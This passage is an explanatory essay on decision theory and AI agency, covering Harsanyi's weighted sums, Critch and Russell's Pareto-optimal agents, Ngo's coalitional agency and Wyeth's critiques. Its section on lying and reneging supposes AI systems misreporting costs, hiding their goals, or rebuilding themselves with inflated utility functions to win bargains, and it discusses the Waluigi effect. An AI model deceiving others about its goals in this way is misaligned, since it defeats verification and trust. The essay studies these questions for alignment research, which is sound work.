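With equal weights, this ranks lotteries exactly as the product does. If $p$ is 1, only Alice's utility matters and the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, so Garrabrant's definition includes such agents as a special case.

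He defends it with a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. He treats the couple as the agent. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, more strongly. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these would fit his story:

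| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| California | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.370 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |

If Atlanta and Boston were the only options, the couple would choose Boston. With an 80% chance of California, they make Atlanta their fallback, because Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants and it is fair for Alice to get what she wants if the offer falls through. Under the independence axiom, the chance of California should not affect their choice between Atlanta and Boston because it is the same in both plans, like the 89 tickets in Allais's case.

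This seems to make the couple exploitable. Suppose the offer falls through and someone charges them a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. If they compare the two cities afresh, they will pay, and end up with a plan they could have had for free. Garrabrant answers that they will not compare the cities afresh, because they chose Atlanta as part of a plan that was fair over all the ways things might have gone, and they keep to it. He thinks they should keep to Atlanta even if they never discussed the fallback, as long as they would have agreed on Atlanta had they thought about it in advance.

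A reader objected that the couple could do better with insurance. Bob could promise to compensate Alice generously if the offer fell through and they moved to Boston, and both might then prefer Boston as the fallback. Garrabrant replied that he chose a large, lifelong decision because such compensation might be impossible. That is a fair reply for this couple, but it means his argument applies only where the members have no good way to compensate each other.

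Another reader proposed keeping the independence axiom by including the job offer in the outcomes, so that "Boston after a failed offer" would have a different utility from "Boston when there was never an offer". This works for any single case, but the utilities would have to change with the odds, and von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted utilities that don't. If the chance of the offer had been 10% instead of 80%, the products would be about 0.16 with Atlanta as the fallback and 0.22 with Boston, so the couple would choose Boston after the same failed offer.

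*On The Independence Axiom* reaches a similar conclusion to Garrabrant's, arguing that an agent can drop independence without becoming exploitable. The couple's ability to keep to a plan protects them, and they would lose the penny if they couldn't resist reconsidering it.

### A sum that serves both

Several readers of Ngo's essay thought he had dismissed Harsanyi's weighted sum too quickly. One argued that Ngo was treating Alice and Bob as if they wanted a fair share, when agents who value every cake equally should prefer a 50% chance of slightly more than ten cakes to five for certain.

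Suppose the merged agent has a budget of 10. Cakes cost 1 each for either Alice or Bob and 2 each for the other, and when they merge, each is equally likely to be the one whose cakes cost less. If the agent splits the budget evenly, that person gets 5 cakes and the other gets 2.5, so Alice and Bob each expect 3.75 when they merge. If it spends the whole budget on the person whose cakes cost less, that person gets 10 and the other gets none, so each expects 5. An agent that maximises an equally weighted sum chooses the second option. So the indifference that worried Ngo has a benefit, because an agent that doesn't care who gets a cake will always buy the cheapest one.

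The all-or-nothing results also depend on every cake being worth the same. If each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get, maximizing an equally weighted sum gives them five each, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give Alice about 6.9 and Bob about 3.1. Most people value a tenth cake less than their first, so maximizing a weighted sum would usually produce a compromise.

A second reader argued that Alice and Bob should want a merge on the Pareto frontier, because any other merge could be improved for one of them without making it worse for the other. The reader added that every merge on the frontier produces an expected-utility maximiser, perhaps after a coin toss to decide which one.

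*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves the main step. We can plot each possible merge as a point, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. A coin toss between two merges gives a point on the straight line between them, so the points form a region without dents. This means that at any point on the frontier, we can draw a straight line that touches the region without crossing it. The slope of this line gives weights for which that point has the highest weighted sum of the two utilities. The weights pick out a single merge where the frontier is curved, but where it is straight, as with the ten cakes, many merges tie, and Alice and Bob need a coin or some other rule to choose among them.

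This also applies to Garrabrant's couple. Moving from Boston to Atlanta raises Alice's utility by 0.2 and lowers Bob's by 0.3, so their plan maximises a weighted sum in which Alice's utility counts for, say, twice as much as Bob's. Without the job offer, they would have chosen Boston, which requires her weight to be less than 1.5 times his. Once the couple has settled on a plan, it acts like some expected-utility maximiser, but which one depends on the odds it faced when it settled. Wentworth and Petersen made much the same point in their argument about agents with gaps in their preferences.

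### Lying, reneging and unreadable goals

Ngo accepts much of the mathematics but doubts that Alice and Bob could reach the frontier. If the merged agent buys cakes for whoever is cheaper to supply, each of them has a reason to lie about costs. Suppose Bob's cakes cost 2 but he convinces the agent that they cost 0.9. It will spend the whole budget on him, and he will get five cakes instead of none. Whoever learns that they will get no more cake also has a strong reason to back out. Outsiders can also interfere. For example, a friend of Alice's might sell the merged agent cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would draw Bob's resources towards feeding her.

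A coin toss before the merge has the same problem. The loser gains nothing by honouring the result, so the incentive to back out is a real difficulty. Ngo also notes that Harsanyi's theorem requires one weighted sum, not a lottery over several. This point is weak, because Alice and Bob can toss the coin before the merged agent exists, and that agent can then meet all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

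Ngo replies to the argument about the frontier with the example of a marriage. If each spouse makes some of the decisions without consulting the other, their choices will sometimes clash, and both could have done better. They could avoid this by making one spouse a dictator who promises to consider the other's wishes. But few people would trust a spouse with that much power, because the dictator would gain by breaking the promise. Both would rather keep some control and put up with the clashes. Ngo thinks countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason. He is interested in agents that can merge only by making some arrangement among their existing selves, and for them Pareto optimality may be the wrong standard.

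AI systems might be able to solve the problem of trust in a way that spouses cannot. Tim Freeman came up with a procedure, called secure joint construction, for a system A that wants to prove to a system B that it runs a certain program. The two systems jointly monitor the building of a successor to A and check that it runs that program. A then hands the successor all its resources and shuts down. B no longer has to trust A's description of itself, because B watched the successor being built.

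Ngo has two objections. First, the procedure shows B which program the successor runs, but this is useful for merging only if the program contains a utility function that B can read. If the program is a neural network that nobody can interpret, B still won't know the successor's goals. Second, even with a readable utility function, A could gain by changing it. To get more in the bargain, A might falsely claim that it gets very angry without cake, and then build a successor that really does get angry, which the procedure would verify.

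A reader suggested that the two sides could bargain over the goals each had originally, using records of how their developers trained them, and added that a superintelligent system could probably guess another's real goals anyway. Ngo doubted this, since a more intelligent opponent is better at both hiding its own goals and uncovering others'. A system's behavior when it was less capable doesn't settle the matter either, because it may have sincerely changed or merely learned to hide what it wants. Another reader thought that AI systems would find ways to reveal their internals to each other when both agreed, and compared this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place. If a flock of geese set off a radar alarm, a spy could tell his own side that no attack was under way.

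If agents with simple utility functions merge most easily, other agents may be pressured to simplify their goals before they understand them. Ngo thinks merging depends on having goals that others can understand, whether or not the agent maximises expected utility. Companies can buy each other fairly easily because they come close to having one easily understood goal, shareholder value. A royal marriage could unify Spain because the rulers' interests stood in for those of their countries, which were far harder to state or combine.

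The two sides therefore make different assumptions. If agents can verify each other's goals and enforce their agreements, the readers are right that merging should produce something close to an expected-utility maximiser. Present AI systems are mostly neural networks whose goals nobody can read reliably, so Ngo's assumptions fit them better. Whether those assumptions will fit much more capable systems depends on how well such systems can inspect each other, and neither side has evidence about that.

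### I cut, you choose

Ngo's alternative is to look for incentive-compatible procedures, in which each participant does best by being honest and following the rules. His favourite example is the old way to share a cake, where one person cuts and the other chooses. If Alice divides the ten cakes into six and four, Bob will take the six, so she divides them into five and five. She doesn't need to know what Bob wants or to trust him, and neither of them has to report a utility function.

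If Alice and Bob used this method to divide the budget of 10, each would get 5 to spend and would expect 3.75 cakes. Each would expect 5 cakes from the agent that buys only the cheaper ones, so they lose a quarter of the cake by using a method that doesn't require trust. The method can also favor the person who cuts when the pieces differ. If Alice knows that Bob cares only about icing, she can put slightly more than half the icing on a small piece and keep the large one for herself.

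Some loss of this kind is often unavoidable. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of an item, and either might value it more, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Ngo grants that we shouldn't expect every problem to have a solution as neat as cake-cutting. He lists some simple candidates, such as giving each subagent sole charge of one type of decision, picking a subagent at random for each decision, voting between two options, or letting one subagent choose another to take charge.

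He compares four things that Alice and Bob could agree on:

| What they agree on | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A complete policy, covering every situation in advance | Can be Pareto optimal | Gives no guidance on problems they did not foresee |
| A single expected-utility maximiser | Meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions | Inflexible, and they may have no way to build it out of themselves |
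| A procedure for making decisions | Flexible, and they can build it | Participants may manipulate it, and its behaviour is hard to analyse |
| An incentive-compatible procedure | Flexible, buildable and resistant to manipulation | Hard to design and to analyse |

In standard bargaining theory, people usually bargain over outcomes. Ngo thinks that agents who will face many unforeseen decisions should bargain over procedures instead, perhaps using Nash's product to choose among them. This is sensible, but he knows of little work on it. The table compares types of agreement but doesn't prove that any particular procedure has the advantages listed. An expected-utility maximiser is also more flexible than the table implies, because it can apply its utility function to new problems as they arise. Its weights are inflexible, though, because Alice and Bob must fix them before they know what those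 problems will be.

### The colour of the cake

Even the weights may change if Alice and Bob disagree about the facts. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that they agree on every probability. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which they disagree, and a robot must divide a single cake between them. Each person gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

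If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs. Both therefore prefer this plan, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

No fixed weights would make the robot do this. If Alice's utility has weight $r$ and Bob's has $1-r$, giving her the cake scores $30r$, halving it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores $30(1-r)$. The robot gives the cake to Alice if $r$ is above 2/3, to Bob if $r$ is below 1/3, and halves it in between, whatever its colour. (At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two options tie, but no way of breaking the tie gives both people 27.)

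Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent must let its priorities shift. After it has made a series of observations, the weight on each person's expected utility is proportional to

$$w_j \times P_j(\text{observations} \mid \text{actions})$$

where $w_j$ is the person's starting weight and $P_j$ is the probability that the person's beliefs gave to those observations, given what the agent did. The agent also uses Alice's beliefs to judge how well an action would serve Alice, and Bob's to judge how well it would serve Bob. If they start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, so Alice gets the whole cake. The effect can build up quickly. If Alice gives each of ten observations a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives each 0.6, she ends up with about eighteen times his weight.

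The proof uses an imaginary coin, weighted by $w_A$ and $w_B$. Depending on how it lands, the agent is either in the world as Alice sees it, with her utility function, or in the world as Bob sees it, with his. A policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it is the best policy for this single problem with some choice of weights. As the agent makes observations, it updates its beliefs about how the coin landed, and the weights shift accordingly. AIXI's programs gain and lose weight in the same way, but here each hypothesis is also paired with a person's utility function. So a merged agent can be an ideal Bayesian planner and still change whose interests it serves. Critch suggests that for a person who worked like this, the shift might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

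This makes precise Wentworth and Lorell's suggestion that committee members who disagree about the odds could bet with each other. Ngo takes it as evidence that agents bargaining over procedures would end up with something like a prediction market, where good forecasters gain influence. The theorem doesn't show that much, because it assumes each person's beliefs and utilities are already known, while Ngo's case for such procedures depends on people being able to lie about both. Critch lists this kind of lying as an open problem, noting that Alice might exaggerate what she could get without a deal, or misstate her beliefs. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind and studied its behaviour in a small environment.

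Critch names other limits. Pareto optimality alone doesn't make a deal acceptable, since a robot that serves only Alice is also Pareto optimal. If Bob knows something Alice doesn't, she should want to learn it from him before betting against him. The theory also treats the robot, like AIXI, as separate from its environment, so it doesn't cover a robot that others can copy or simulate.

The shifting weights also raise the same problem as the coin toss. Bob agrees to the bet because he expects 27 from it. Once the robot sees a red cake, Bob can expect nothing and would do better to take back control and insist on half. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such a contract helps only if both sides are still willing to uphold it after the bets are settled.

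## Richard Ngo's coalitional agent

Ngo's interest in procedures such as cut-and-choose is part of a larger theory. He wants a scale-free account of agency, one that applies equally to the parts of a mind, a person, a company and a country. He proposes that agents at all these levels are coalitions of subagents that compete and cooperate, and that the subagents are usually coalitions too. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proposed something similar for minds in *The Society of Mind* in 1986. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI before becoming an independent researcher, hopes to express the theory mathematically but calls his ideas so far half-formed.

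### The theist who stops believing in souls

Ngo grants that expected utility theory works well for one-off choices between fixed options, as in much of economics. He objects to it as a model of agents that learn. The theory keeps an agent's beliefs separate from its goals, but real agents express both in the same concepts, so when learning changes the concepts, it changes the goals too.

His earlier essay *Coalitional agency* gives the example of a medieval theist whose highest goal is for their soul to go to heaven. If this person learns enough to conclude that souls, heaven and hell do not exist, the sensible response is to drop the goal or adopt a related one, such as avoiding torture while alive. If the goal could never change, the theist's actions would depend on increasingly convoluted hypotheticals in which God exists.

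AIXI avoids this problem only because its only goal is to maximise reward, which is defined as a number in each percept. That definition stays the same whatever AIXI learns about the world. The complaint still applies to maximisers whose goals are about the world, which include most of the goals we would want to give a machine.

Ngo also objects that agents often learn what works by trial and error, long before they have any idea why. A child who has learned to ride a bicycle does not steer by working out the consequences of each movement. This counts against AIXI as a description of such agents, but less against reward maximisation. AIQI, for example, predicts its reward directly from its history, without a model of the world.

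### Goals as stubborn beliefs

Ngo thinks that active inference, a theory from neuroscience, handles beliefs and goals better. It describes the brain as a stack of layers. Each layer predicts the activity of the one below, the lowest predicts the signals from the senses, and prediction errors travel back up the stack. For example, you may see nothing in a picture of black and white blotches until someone tells you it contains a dog. That expectation then passes down to the layers that detect shapes, and once they detect the dog, you can't stop seeing it.

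When a prediction conflicts with an observation, the agent can change the prediction or act to make it come true. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can accept being cold or put on a coat. In active inference, a goal is a belief so firm that it is easier to change the world than to give up the belief.

We can write such a goal as a probability distribution over outcomes and use the base-two logarithm of each probability as that outcome's utility. If the agent's goal gives warmth a probability of 0.8 and cold 0.2, their utilities are −0.32 and −2.32. A plan with a 90% chance of warmth then has an expected utility of −0.52, and a plan with a 50% chance has −1.32. If we ignore the value of gathering information, an active inference agent picks the plan with the higher expected utility, so Ngo regards expected-utility maximisation as a special case of the theory.

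One reader pointed out that biases and addictions are also hard to change, so this definition would count them as goals. Ngo himself objects that active inference allows for strategy between agents but not between the goals inside one agent. A goal's biggest obstacle is often another goal, and he expects any goal that can learn from experience to learn to avoid or win such conflicts. For example, a smoker who wants to quit may hide the cigarettes.

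He therefore defines a subagent as a cluster of beliefs and goals that are roughly consistent with each other. A strict standard of consistency gives small subagents, such as someone's beliefs and desires about a single object, while a looser one might count a whole ideology as a subagent. Subagents can also overlap, since they share many facts and memories.

### A market, an auction and a vote

Subagents often make conflicting predictions. The usual way to combine these is to take an average that gives more weight to the more confident ones, but this rewards exaggeration. Suppose one subagent thinks the chance of rain is 0.8, another thinks it is 0.4, and the agent takes the simple average, 0.6. By reporting 1 instead of 0.8, the first can raise the average to 0.7, which is closer to what it believes.

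Ngo would use a prediction market instead, as logical induction does, and treat its prices as the whole agent's beliefs. Subagents can specialise in topics they know well, and they expect to lose money if they trade against their own beliefs.

A market works less well for choosing plans. A subagent that expects a holiday in Lisbon can profit by betting on the flight alone, but one that wants the holiday needs the flight, the hotel and the time off work together. So Ngo would auction control over whole plans, as in the theory of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that follows, so a subagent that overstates the value of its plan loses money.

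Subagents may also disagree about how much reward a plan has earned. A market can't settle this, because no later fact shows who was right about values, as the weather does for predictions of rain. Ngo's solution is a random ballot, which Newberry and Ord had proposed for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. Each subagent votes for its favourite option and the agent draws one vote at random, so an option with 40% of the vote has a 40% chance of winning. The random draw avoids Arrow's theorem, which shows that every non-random way of combining rankings of three or more options violates at least one of a short list of fairness conditions.

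The vote also produces a probability distribution over outcomes, which is the kind of goal active inference uses. The agent can judge a plan by how far its likely outcomes diverge from the vote. If the vote splits 40 to 60 between two outcomes, a plan that makes them equally likely diverges from it by 0.03 bits on a standard measure. A plan that gives the first outcome a 90% chance and the second 10% diverges by 1.08 bits.

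The three mechanisms might not stay incentive-compatible when one agent combines them. A subagent that wants a picnic could overpay for shares in dry weather, because a drier forecast would make its plan look more attractive. A reader raised a similar worry that a subagent might overbid in the auctions to mislead the others and profit later. Ngo has not proved that the combined system resists such tactics.

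Another reader suggested using two markets of the same kind. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version of expected utility theory can represent an agent's preferences with two probability distributions, one for how likely each event is and one that the reader calls "shouldness". An event's expected utility is its shouldness divided by its probability, so an event with a shouldness of 0.3 and a probability of 0.2 has an expected utility of 1.5. But bets on shouldness could only pay out according to what the coalition itself eventually decides, which the reader admits is somewhat circular.

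### A compromise worth 0.54

Random ballots give subagents a reason to make deals. Suppose three subagents hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the votes, and each values its own favourite option at 1 and the others' favourites at 0. If they all vote for their favourites, their expected values are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. Now suppose the second and third each value a compromise option at 0.9. If both vote for it, it has a 60% chance of winning, and each has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54.

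The bargaining can then continue. If all three subagents value some other option at 0.7, they would all vote for it, because the first prefers it to its expected 0.4 and the other two prefer it to their 0.54. Ngo expects many rounds of such deals to produce a hierarchy of coalitions.

But each party to a deal would do better still by breaking it. Here is what the second and third subagents expect from the original compromise:

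| | Second expects | Third expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote for their favourites | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Both vote for the compromise | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Only the second breaks the deal | 0.575 | 0.225 |
| Only the third breaks the deal | 0.315 | 0.565 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Under a random ballot, a subagent does best by voting for its favourite whatever the others do. The method is therefore incentive-compatible for each voter separately, but the method itself gives no one a reason to keep a promise to vote for something else.

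If the subagents vote repeatedly and can see each other's votes, they can threaten to end the deal after a single betrayal. The second subagent gains 0.035 by breaking its promise once and then loses 0.19 in every later vote. So it should keep its promise if the chance of another vote is at least about 16%, and the third needs an even smaller chance. This condition should easily hold for an agent that makes thousands of similar decisions, but it would not hold for a single momentous choice.

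Subagents that exist at different times are harder to bind. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo treats a person's younger selves as members of the coalition, and points out that a later self may be under great pressure to break commitments made by a badly mistaken younger self. The younger self usually can't predict whether its successor will keep them. Ngo suggests that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has no reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. He hopes to show that many kinds of agent would settle on keeping such commitments, but has not yet done so.

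Ngo acknowledges that random ballots also reward threats once bargaining is allowed. The third subagent might announce that it will vote for something the second subagent values at −1. Without a deal, the second would then expect 0.35 − 0.25, or 0.10, so it might accept much worse terms than before. Subagents do better in negotiations if they start from extreme positions, so the design could encourage extreme subagents.

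Another danger is what the economist Robin Hanson calls organisational rot, in which the boundaries between an organisation's parts break down and the organisation works less and less well. Ngo thinks coalitions are prone to this because so many subagents have a say in each decision. He suggests giving subagents clearly separate areas of responsibility, or reorganising them from time to time, though they may not trust a reorganisation imposed from above.

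### Would bargainers choose this design?

Ngo arrives at coalitions by two routes. One starts from expected-utility maximisers such as Alice and Bob, who bargain over a procedure for making decisions. The other starts from active inference and adds the market, the auction and the vote. His "coalitional agency hypothesis" is that, under ideal conditions, maximisers who bargained over procedures would in many cases converge on something like the design he builds from active inference. If they did, we could treat the market's prices as the beliefs of the coalition as a whole, and the result of the vote as its goals.

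No one has proved the hypothesis. Critch's theorem about bets on the future gives it some support but does not cover auctions or random ballots.

One reader argued that incentive compatibility can't distinguish a coalition from any other group. Suppose that under some procedure Alice does best by exaggerating her wishes by a fifth. We can add a first step that does this for her. She then does best by being honest, and the outcome is the same. Economists call the general result the revelation principle. The reader proposed treating a group as a single agent to the extent that its choices are Pareto optimal, with lies and broken promises making it less of one. This definition would bring back the standard that Ngo wanted to replace, but the objection shows that Ngo needs to state more precisely which procedures count.

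*Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) uses game theory to study a related question, which is when a series of binding agreements that merge groups into larger ones ends with everyone in a single coalition. The answer depends heavily on how the groups share their gains. In the paper's model, if they divide the long-run gains from each merger instead of the immediate ones, $n$ agents reach a single coalition within $n-1$ moves. The paper also notes that software agents can easily make agreements binding, for example with deposits that they forfeit if they leave. But a coalition can be efficient for its members while acting as a cartel towards everyone else. The results also don't show whether the members would choose Ngo's market, auction and vote, because they only concern whether a coalition forms.

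### Subagents as probability distributions

The main formal work on Ngo's idea is *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The paper represents each subagent as a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes and uses $\log P_i$ as its utility, as in active inference. Ngo and his co-authors chose this utility because most neural networks, including language models, are trained to maximise the logarithm of the probability they give to the training data.

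To combine the subagents, they add up these utilities with weights $\beta_i$ that sum to one and turn the result back into probabilities:

$$P(o) \propto \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

This is called logarithmic pooling. It uses the same weighted sum of utilities as Harsanyi's theorem, but the agent draws an outcome at random from $P$ instead of choosing the one with the highest sum. A subagent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under $P$ than under its own distribution.

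Suppose two subagents with equal weights are planning an evening. Both strongly favour cooking, and they differ slightly over phoning a friend and going for a run. (The numbers are mine, with utilities in natural logarithms.)

| Distribution used | Cook | Phone | Run | First's utility | Second's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first's own | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.375 | −0.458 |
| The second's own | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.458 | −0.375 |
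| Ordinary average | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.417 | −0.417 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 | −0.360 | −0.360 |

Both subagents do better under the logarithmic pool than under their own distributions, because the pool moves some probability to the option they both like, but they do worse under the ordinary average.

Lee and colleagues prove that an ordinary average can never make one subagent better off without making another worse off. We can see why by adding up the gains, weighted by $\beta_i$. The total is

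$$-\sum_{i,j} \beta_i \beta_j\, \mathrm{KL}(P_j \,\|\, P_i)$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(P_j \,\|\, P_i)$ measures how much worse $P_i$ does than $P_j$ at predicting outcomes drawn from $P_j$. This is never negative, so the total gain is never positive.

Taking an average is equivalent to picking one subagent at random and letting it decide, and the random ballot in Ngo's design does much the same if the subagents don't bargain first. So by this paper's standard, the ballot is a poor way to combine subagents unless they can make and keep deals like the one worth 0.54.

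Logarithmic pooling can't benefit everyone either if there are only two possible outcomes, because the pool's probability for each outcome lies between those of the two subagents. If one subagent gives cooking a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it a probability of 0.7, the pool is good for the second and bad for the first, which wanted cooking to be more likely. If they favour different outcomes, the pool is bad for both.

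The gains in the table depend on an odd baseline, because the theory assumes that a subagent in sole control would act at random according to its own distribution. If it always cooked instead, each subagent's utility would be −0.105, far better than the pool offers. No coalition could improve on what a subagent gets by always choosing its favourite outcome, so the theorem does not show that expected-utility maximisers would gain by joining one. The theorem also takes the subagents' distributions and weights as given, so it does not address lying, which was Ngo's main reason for wanting incentive-compatible procedures.

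Lee and colleagues also prove that any agent in their framework is a pool of as many different subagents as we like. For example, we can split an agent into two by shifting one copy towards some outcome and the other away from it by the same amount, so that the changes cancel when we pool them. We therefore learn nothing about a system from the fact that it can be described as a coalition. The condition that every subagent strictly benefits is more informative and harder to meet. Splitting an agent into slightly altered copies of itself never meets it, and some groups of subagents can't meet it whatever their weights.

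They apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to prompt the model into behaving in the opposite way. Suppose training increases the weight of a benevolent subagent, "Luigi", while the model's overall behaviour stays almost the same. Something must then offset Luigi's gain, so either a subagent with opposing tendencies gains weight or other subagents with tendencies like Luigi's lose some. They also prove that, for a given small amount of change to the model, developers can reduce bad outcomes more by first bringing out the hostile subagent and then suppressing it than by only strengthening Luigi. Lee and colleagues caution that their subagents need not correspond to any component researchers could identify inside a real model.

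### The same kind of thing at every level

Jan Kulveit argues in *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue with the language model Claude, that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of agents that contain other agents. He compares this to the state of strategy before game theory. He sets three requirements. The whole and its parts must be the same type of mathematical object. The theory must be able to describe real situations, such as a conflict between levels or a whole that gains power at its members' expense. Its objects must have something like beliefs and goals. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails the first requirement, because a contract is not an agent.

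Ngo's design risks failing in the same way, since a market, an auction and a vote are procedures. He therefore cares whether prices and votes can count as the beliefs and goals of the whole agent. Logarithmic pooling meets the first requirement exactly, because pooling distributions produces another distribution. It does less well on the second, since the subagents in that theory never act against each other.

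Kulveit has no complete account of when a collection of agents is itself an agent. As a practical test, he asks whether attributing beliefs and goals to the collection helps predict what it will do. This often works for a company, but not for a crowd in a shopping centre.

A reviewer of his essay proposed a mathematical test under which a choice shows intent if, for some beliefs and some utility function, it is the single best choice available. Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both toss coins. Each player's choice can show intent, because a player who thinks the other will predict and counter any fixed choice does best to toss a coin. But the pair shows no collective intent. The coin tosses make four outcomes equally likely, and whatever the pair's utility function, it could do at least as well by choosing the best of the four. If both players instead choose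 heads, they could be a single agent that wants two heads.

This test rules out some of the coalitions Ngo has in mind. If Alice and Bob preferred a fair coin toss for all ten cakes to either of them getting the cakes for certain, they would have no collective intent, because no single utility function could rank the coin toss above both certain outcomes. Someone who thinks fair coalitions are agents would have to reject the test.

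Several readers doubted that a theory of agency can be scale-free. Evolution selects the parts of an individual together, since they survive or die together, but members of a community can succeed at each other's expense. One reader concluded that the level of the individual will always be special for evolved agents. The same reader expected size to matter among human groups too, because everyone can know everyone else in a group of up to about 150 people, while a larger group needs hierarchy and bureaucracy.

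Another reader suggested that selection determines how far ahead agents plan. A company can make ten-year investments, for instance, if no competitor could bankrupt it within ten years. But the reader thought this would not explain how millions of people build a country and send astronauts to the Moon. To explain that, we would also need to know how intelligent agents extend their values beyond the groups in which they evolved.

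These objections do not rule out a theory that has the same form at every level but different values for quantities such as how easily members can leave. But Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can benefit from joining a coalition while one of the agent's own subagents loses, so what holds at one level need not hold at the next.

### Picking up a cup

Wyeth, whose doctoral research Hutter advises, has argued with Ngo directly about this. Wyeth understood Ngo to be saying that all agents consist of cooperating subagents, that agents need subagents to handle domains where they must invent new concepts, and that AIXI is therefore irrelevant to understanding agency.

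Wyeth objected that if every agent consists of subagents, we can keep dividing agents forever. Without a stopping point, the definition may not even distinguish agents from other things, since any material consists of molecules that in a sense cooperate. Ngo answered that the division ends with parts whose tasks, such as recognising shapes, are too simple to require new concepts. He is willing to call these parts utility maximisers with a narrow scope. A subagent for picking up a cup might have a utility of 1 if it picks up the cup within the next second, 0 if it doesn't, and −10 if it knocks the cup over. There is so little to plan in one second that planning is hard to distinguish from habit.

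This answer ends the regress, but it means that some agents are not coalitions. Wyeth makes the same point with a basic chess engine, but neither that example nor MC-AIXI-CTW settles the claim about agents that must invent new concepts.

Wyeth also asked what a coalition is for, if not to form accurate beliefs and pursue goals. Evolution and training favour intelligence because it helps an agent learn about the world and get what it needs. They should favour subagents only to the extent that subagents help with this, and the coalition would then behave much like an agent with one set of beliefs and goals. Wyeth argued that Ngo's theory is a real rival to expected utility only if the subagents have distinct aims and their compromises produce behaviour that no maximiser would show.

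Ngo replied that an agent's parts may have different ontologies, or sets of concepts for describing the world. Suppose a planning subagent proposes a clever, convoluted plan. Another subagent can't criticise the plan in the planner's terms, but its rules of thumb suggest that the plan will fail. If both subagents influence the decision, the agent can use the warning without translating it. Ngo thinks that merging the two ontologies would take a lot of effort and lose something, just as a merger of political factions usually neglects issues that one of them cared about.

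But a single maximiser could use the same warning. If four out of five plans that worried the second subagent have failed, the maximiser can treat its worry as evidence without knowing the reason for it. A reader objected to Ngo's theory as a whole on similar grounds, arguing that an individual agent can choose to listen to others without being a coalition. Ngo compared this to saying that economists don't need the concept of a company because individuals could make the same contracts with each other. That is a good defence of coalitions as a convenient description, but it doesn't show that a coalition can do anything that a maximiser with good advisers can't.

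Ngo agrees that coalitional agents and AIXI-like agents become the same in the limit of perfect planning. Stockfish, a very strong chess program, will play moves that violate ordinary chess intuition when its calculations strongly indicate that they work. An agent that could plan this precisely in the real world would not need dissenting subagents to protect it from its own mistakes. Ngo thinks AIXI becomes relevant again only at that point, which he places well past what he would call superintelligence. Until then, he expects coalitions to be the better model.

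Wyeth then asked whether Ngo was only claiming that real agents use coalitions to approximate an agent with beliefs and goals, which Wyeth would find plausible. Ngo said he was claiming more. He thinks we don't yet know what it would mean to approximate such an agent in realistic conditions, because such agents, as theorists now define them, can't learn new concepts.

AIXI does not need to invent concepts, because it considers every computable hypothesis from the start, so this criticism is fairer when applied to limited agents with a fixed list of hypotheses. Logical induction and the auction of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer let a limited agent add hypotheses as it goes. Both work by letting many small programs compete for influence, which makes them look more like Ngo's design than like AIXI. But the programs in the auction do not need to have their own values, so their success would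 not show that agents need subagents with conflicting goals.

Wyeth has since moved some way towards Ngo's view. He now doubts that Bayesianism fully explains intelligence and is no longer sure that research on agency should start from it. He credits conversations with Ngo and Demski, and a thesis by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg. He doubts that an agent inside our universe ever has the true hypothesis among those it considers. He adds that when running time is limited, it seems impossible to build a mixture that covers all hypotheses within the limit, as AIXI's prior does for computable ones. When the true hypothesis is missing, he regards Bayesian updating as one of several ways to combine expert advice, though an unusually principled one. He still endorses it where we can write down a reasonable set of hypotheses that contains the truth, and he remains unconvinced that coalitions are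 the right alternative.

Wyeth's *We are confused about agency* (February 2026) questions the slogan in its title, which is common among researchers in this field. It describes the slogan as a sign of membership in a research culture that grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose members often use it to argue for delaying AI until the mathematics is better understood. Wyeth was unsure whether the slogan is true. In the discussion that followed, one side argued that expected utility theory has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better theory remains to be found, as the anomalies in physics did before Einstein. The other side replied that the theory works well for ideal agents, and that we have no reason to expect a single elegant theory of limited agents, so different models may suit different aspects of agency.

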